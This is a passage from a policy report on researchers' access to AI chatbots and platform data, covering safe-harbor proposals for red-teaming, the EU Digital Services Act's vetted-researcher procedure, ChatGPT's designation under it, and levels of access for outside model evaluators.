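The British government paid for Isambard-AI, a supercomputer with 5,448 Nvidia chips that opened at the University of Bristol in 2025. Here too, Nvidia supplied the chips but did not donate them. The machine has roughly 0.03% of the world's stock of AI chips, measured in H100 equivalents, but a project with a large share of it could still do work that no ordinary department could afford.

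### Testing a product without asking

A researcher can also buy access to a commercial model and test it without telling the developer. This is the most direct way to learn what a chatbot says, but a psychologist, like a red-teamer, could lose their account this way. Messages written in the character of a suicidal 14-year-old may trigger the same safety flags as real ones.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked AI companies to make two promises to researchers who test their models in good faith and report flaws responsibly. The legal promise was not to sue them, and the technical promise was not to close their accounts for this work, or at least to give them a fair appeal. To keep criminals from claiming these protections by posing as researchers, Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vouch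 for people in advance, and that companies could judge everyone else by what they did. Hundreds of researchers signed an open letter in support.

Companies have been more willing to make the legal promise than the technical one. Several, including OpenAI, had already promised not to sue people who report ordinary security bugs. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes for other firms, published a standard promise for AI research that its clients can adopt. OpenAI's appeals through its help centre and Anthropic's exemptions for close collaborators both fall short of the technical promise. No frontier AI company appears to have made both promises in full.

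The technical promise probably matters more to academics, who are far more likely to lose an account than to be sued. The US Copyright Office took a similar view in 2024 when it refused to exempt AI research from a law against bypassing digital locks. It did so partly because it thought the researchers' main problem was the companies' control over their own platforms, not that law.

Account protection would help the psychologist find out what ChatGPT says to a pretend teenager, but not what it says to real ones. For that, researchers can ask volunteers for their chats, but the volunteers may not be typical. Suppose 10% of teenage users are heavy users, and they are three times as likely as others to take part. Their share of the sample would be

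(0.1 × 3) / (0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.3 / 1.2 = 25%.

The study would then contain two and a half times as many heavy users as it should. Researchers could easily correct for this if they knew the true share of heavy users, but only OpenAI knows it.

### The European right to data

The EU's Digital Services Act tries to solve this problem by law. Article 40 requires the largest online platforms and search engines to give researchers data for studying "systemic risks", which include harm to minors, mental health, elections and fundamental rights. It covers only services that the European Commission has designated as very large, meaning they have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population.

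Data that anyone can see on a service, such as public posts, are the simpler case. Researchers ask the company directly, and they don't need a university post. For internal data, they have to become "vetted researchers". The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) describe the procedure, which took effect on 29 October 2025:

1. The researcher applies through an EU portal, either to the regulator at home or to the one in the country where the company has its EU base, which for most large platforms is Ireland.
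2. The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose the project's funding, protect the data, ask for no more than the study needs, and promise to publish the results free of charge.
3. The regulator in the company's country decides, normally within 80 working days, or about four months.
4. If it approves, it sends the company a formal request that specifies the data and how the researcher will get them. The researcher may receive a copy or may have to work inside a secure system.
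5. The company can ask for changes and give reasons. Commercial secrecy may justify tighter security but not an automatic refusal.

The regulator, rather than the company, therefore chooses the researcher, which is the main advantage over every voluntary scheme. The regulator can be strict.

Catalina Goanta, Adriana Iamnitchi and colleagues at two Dutch universities applied on the day the portal opened for TikTok data on how paid political content spread during Romania's 2024 presidential election. Two of the three applicants had taken part in a pilot of the procedure. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) report in *If at first you don't succeed* that the Irish regulator rejected the request in February 2026 for failing five of the seven conditions. The regulator found that they had not proved they worked at a university, because their documents were not in an official language of the authority making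 the decision.

The two researchers admit they made mistakes, and they applied before the regulators had published much guidance. They now advise colleagues to treat an application as a legal case brought by the whole university, with its lawyers, security staff and data protection officer involved from the start. A well-staffed university can do that, but a doctoral student in a small department probably can't, and might run out of funding before the process is over.

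One of the five failures was that the team had not explained its independence from commercial interests in enough detail. A professor who holds a Google gift or OpenAI credits could therefore have more to explain than one with only public money. A company's support could make it harder to get data that that company would not share voluntarily. It is unclear how strict regulators will be about this.

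Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, some of them about AI features, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports a Commission official saying that nobody had yet obtained data. On 16 September, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, told a conference that regulators had still not approved any request for internal data, according to Bruns's notes, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026).

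AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit, has waited longest. It asked for data on chatbots in February 2024, when the right was supposed to take effect, to study them before the European elections that June. The detailed rules arrived 20 months later. It has since asked how many people still visit websites after Google shows them an AI Overview, the AI-written summary above its search results (AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*).

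### Does the right cover chatbots?

The European Commission designated ChatGPT on 31 August 2026, making it the first AI chatbot under the Digital Services Act's strictest rules (Schumacher 2026: *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*). It classed ChatGPT as a search engine because ChatGPT can search the web in response to a prompt. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (National Law Review 2026: *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act*). A psychologist who applied in the first week of January could expect a decision by about the end of April if the Irish regulator kept to its deadline.

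That classification could be a problem for the psychologist. ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million users in the EU, but it is only one part of the product, and a teenager confiding in ChatGPT isn't searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think the chat function may still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess, which would help the psychologist's case. They also point out that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messaging, a precedent OpenAI could cite in response.

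Vermeulen and Lemoine add that AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to study Google. This appears to be a mistake, since AlgorithmWatch describes only a request for access, and Weller reported no approvals in a talk two weeks later.

The simpler right to public data will probably help researchers less with chatbots than with social media, because conversations with ChatGPT, unlike posts on X, normally aren't public. It may still help researchers collect the answers and adverts that ChatGPT shows. When the Commission fined X, it found that charging researchers for public data can break the law, and that a company may not turn them away for lacking a university post (Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access*).

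A researcher who gets access still depends on the company to hand over complete and accurate data. Victor Alamercery, who works on the Act at the Commission, told a Paris meeting in November 2026 that researchers would have to check the data against advertising registers, transparency reports and court documents, according to Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS : l'Europe force l'ouverture des données, leur exploitation reste verrouillée*. Researchers also have to request data they can't see. Companies must publish catalogues of their internal data, but Weller called the existing ones superficial. Regulators can also withdraw access at any time, according to the law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*.

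The Commission began a review of the whole Act on 4 December 2026 and aims to finish by November 2027 (The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026)). The review will cover which services fall under the Act, so it could settle whether chatbots need their own category.

### Access for outside evaluators

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models. Signatories agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to their models, information about them and enough time. Nobody has defined "appropriate" precisely. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access.

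| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the company tells them | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, black-box | Send prompts and read answers | Very little | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| 2, grey-box | Also see some internal signals, such as the probability of each word | A substantial amount | A model with much greater abilities |
| 3, white-box | See all the internals and retrain the model | Nearly everything relevant | A leap in abilities, or a release that depends on the result |

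Deeper access mainly makes evaluators less likely to miss something. A model might fail to explain how to make a weapon because it lacks the information or because a filter blocked the answer, and an evaluator at the first level may not be able to tell which. Evaluators also need time, but Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025.

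An academic who downloads an open-weight model gets the third level of model access immediately and for as long as they need it, though perhaps with little information about how the developer trained the model. For closed models, the code helps evaluators whom the company has accepted, but it doesn't entitle professors to anything. It also focuses on severe dangers such as weapons, so it would not help much with research on loneliness.

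US law has no equivalent of Article 40. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which US senators introduced in 2022 and again in 2023, would have let NSF approve research projects and required platforms to supply the data. Its sponsors wrote it for social media, and Congress didn't pass it. The draft SAFE AI Act, which was before Congress in December 2026, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to the AI policy publication Transformer. That would help regulators more than academics. American researchers can still use Article 40 if they study risks in the EU, because applicants don't have to live there.

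### Why companies limit access

Companies have real reasons to refuse. Conversations with a chatbot can be more intimate than what people post in public, and removing names doesn't always hide who wrote them. Researchers can also misuse data. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, an academic's app collected the data of millions of Facebook users, which then went to a political consultancy.

But companies don't always apply the privacy argument consistently. Weller noted that platforms which called their data too sensitive for researchers also sell data to customers. Burnat and Davidson found that at the end of 2024, X, Reddit, TikTok and Meta restricted researchers' access but still gave commercial partners extensive access. Secure systems that let researchers analyse records without copying them would address much of the privacy concern.

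Charnock and colleagues describe the risks of opening up a model itself to outside evaluators. Evaluators sometimes need a version without safeguards, which a dishonest evaluator could use to plan a cyberattack. Even the probabilities a model gives for each word can help a rival work out the model's size. An evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally pass ideas between them. Supervising outsiders also takes staff away from other work.

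They think companies can handle most of this with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, logs of what visitors open, and a staff member who deals with the evaluators. This is probably right for a few chosen organisations, but it is harder to do for a thousand university groups, and some of the technical tools are still slow or awkward. So a company has a fair case for limiting how many people get deep access, but not for being the only one to choose them, since a regulator or a university consortium could do that.

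### What only the company has

Only the company has its usage records, its training data and its unreleased models, which may be months ahead of anything an academic can test. EU law requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but a summary won't usually show whether the data included a particular article or medical forum.

OpenAI can also run experiments on its own product. A psychologist can pay volunteers to use a different chatbot for a month, but only OpenAI could give half a million teenagers a version of ChatGPT that ends long conversations early, and later compare their loneliness with that of another half a million who kept the usual version.
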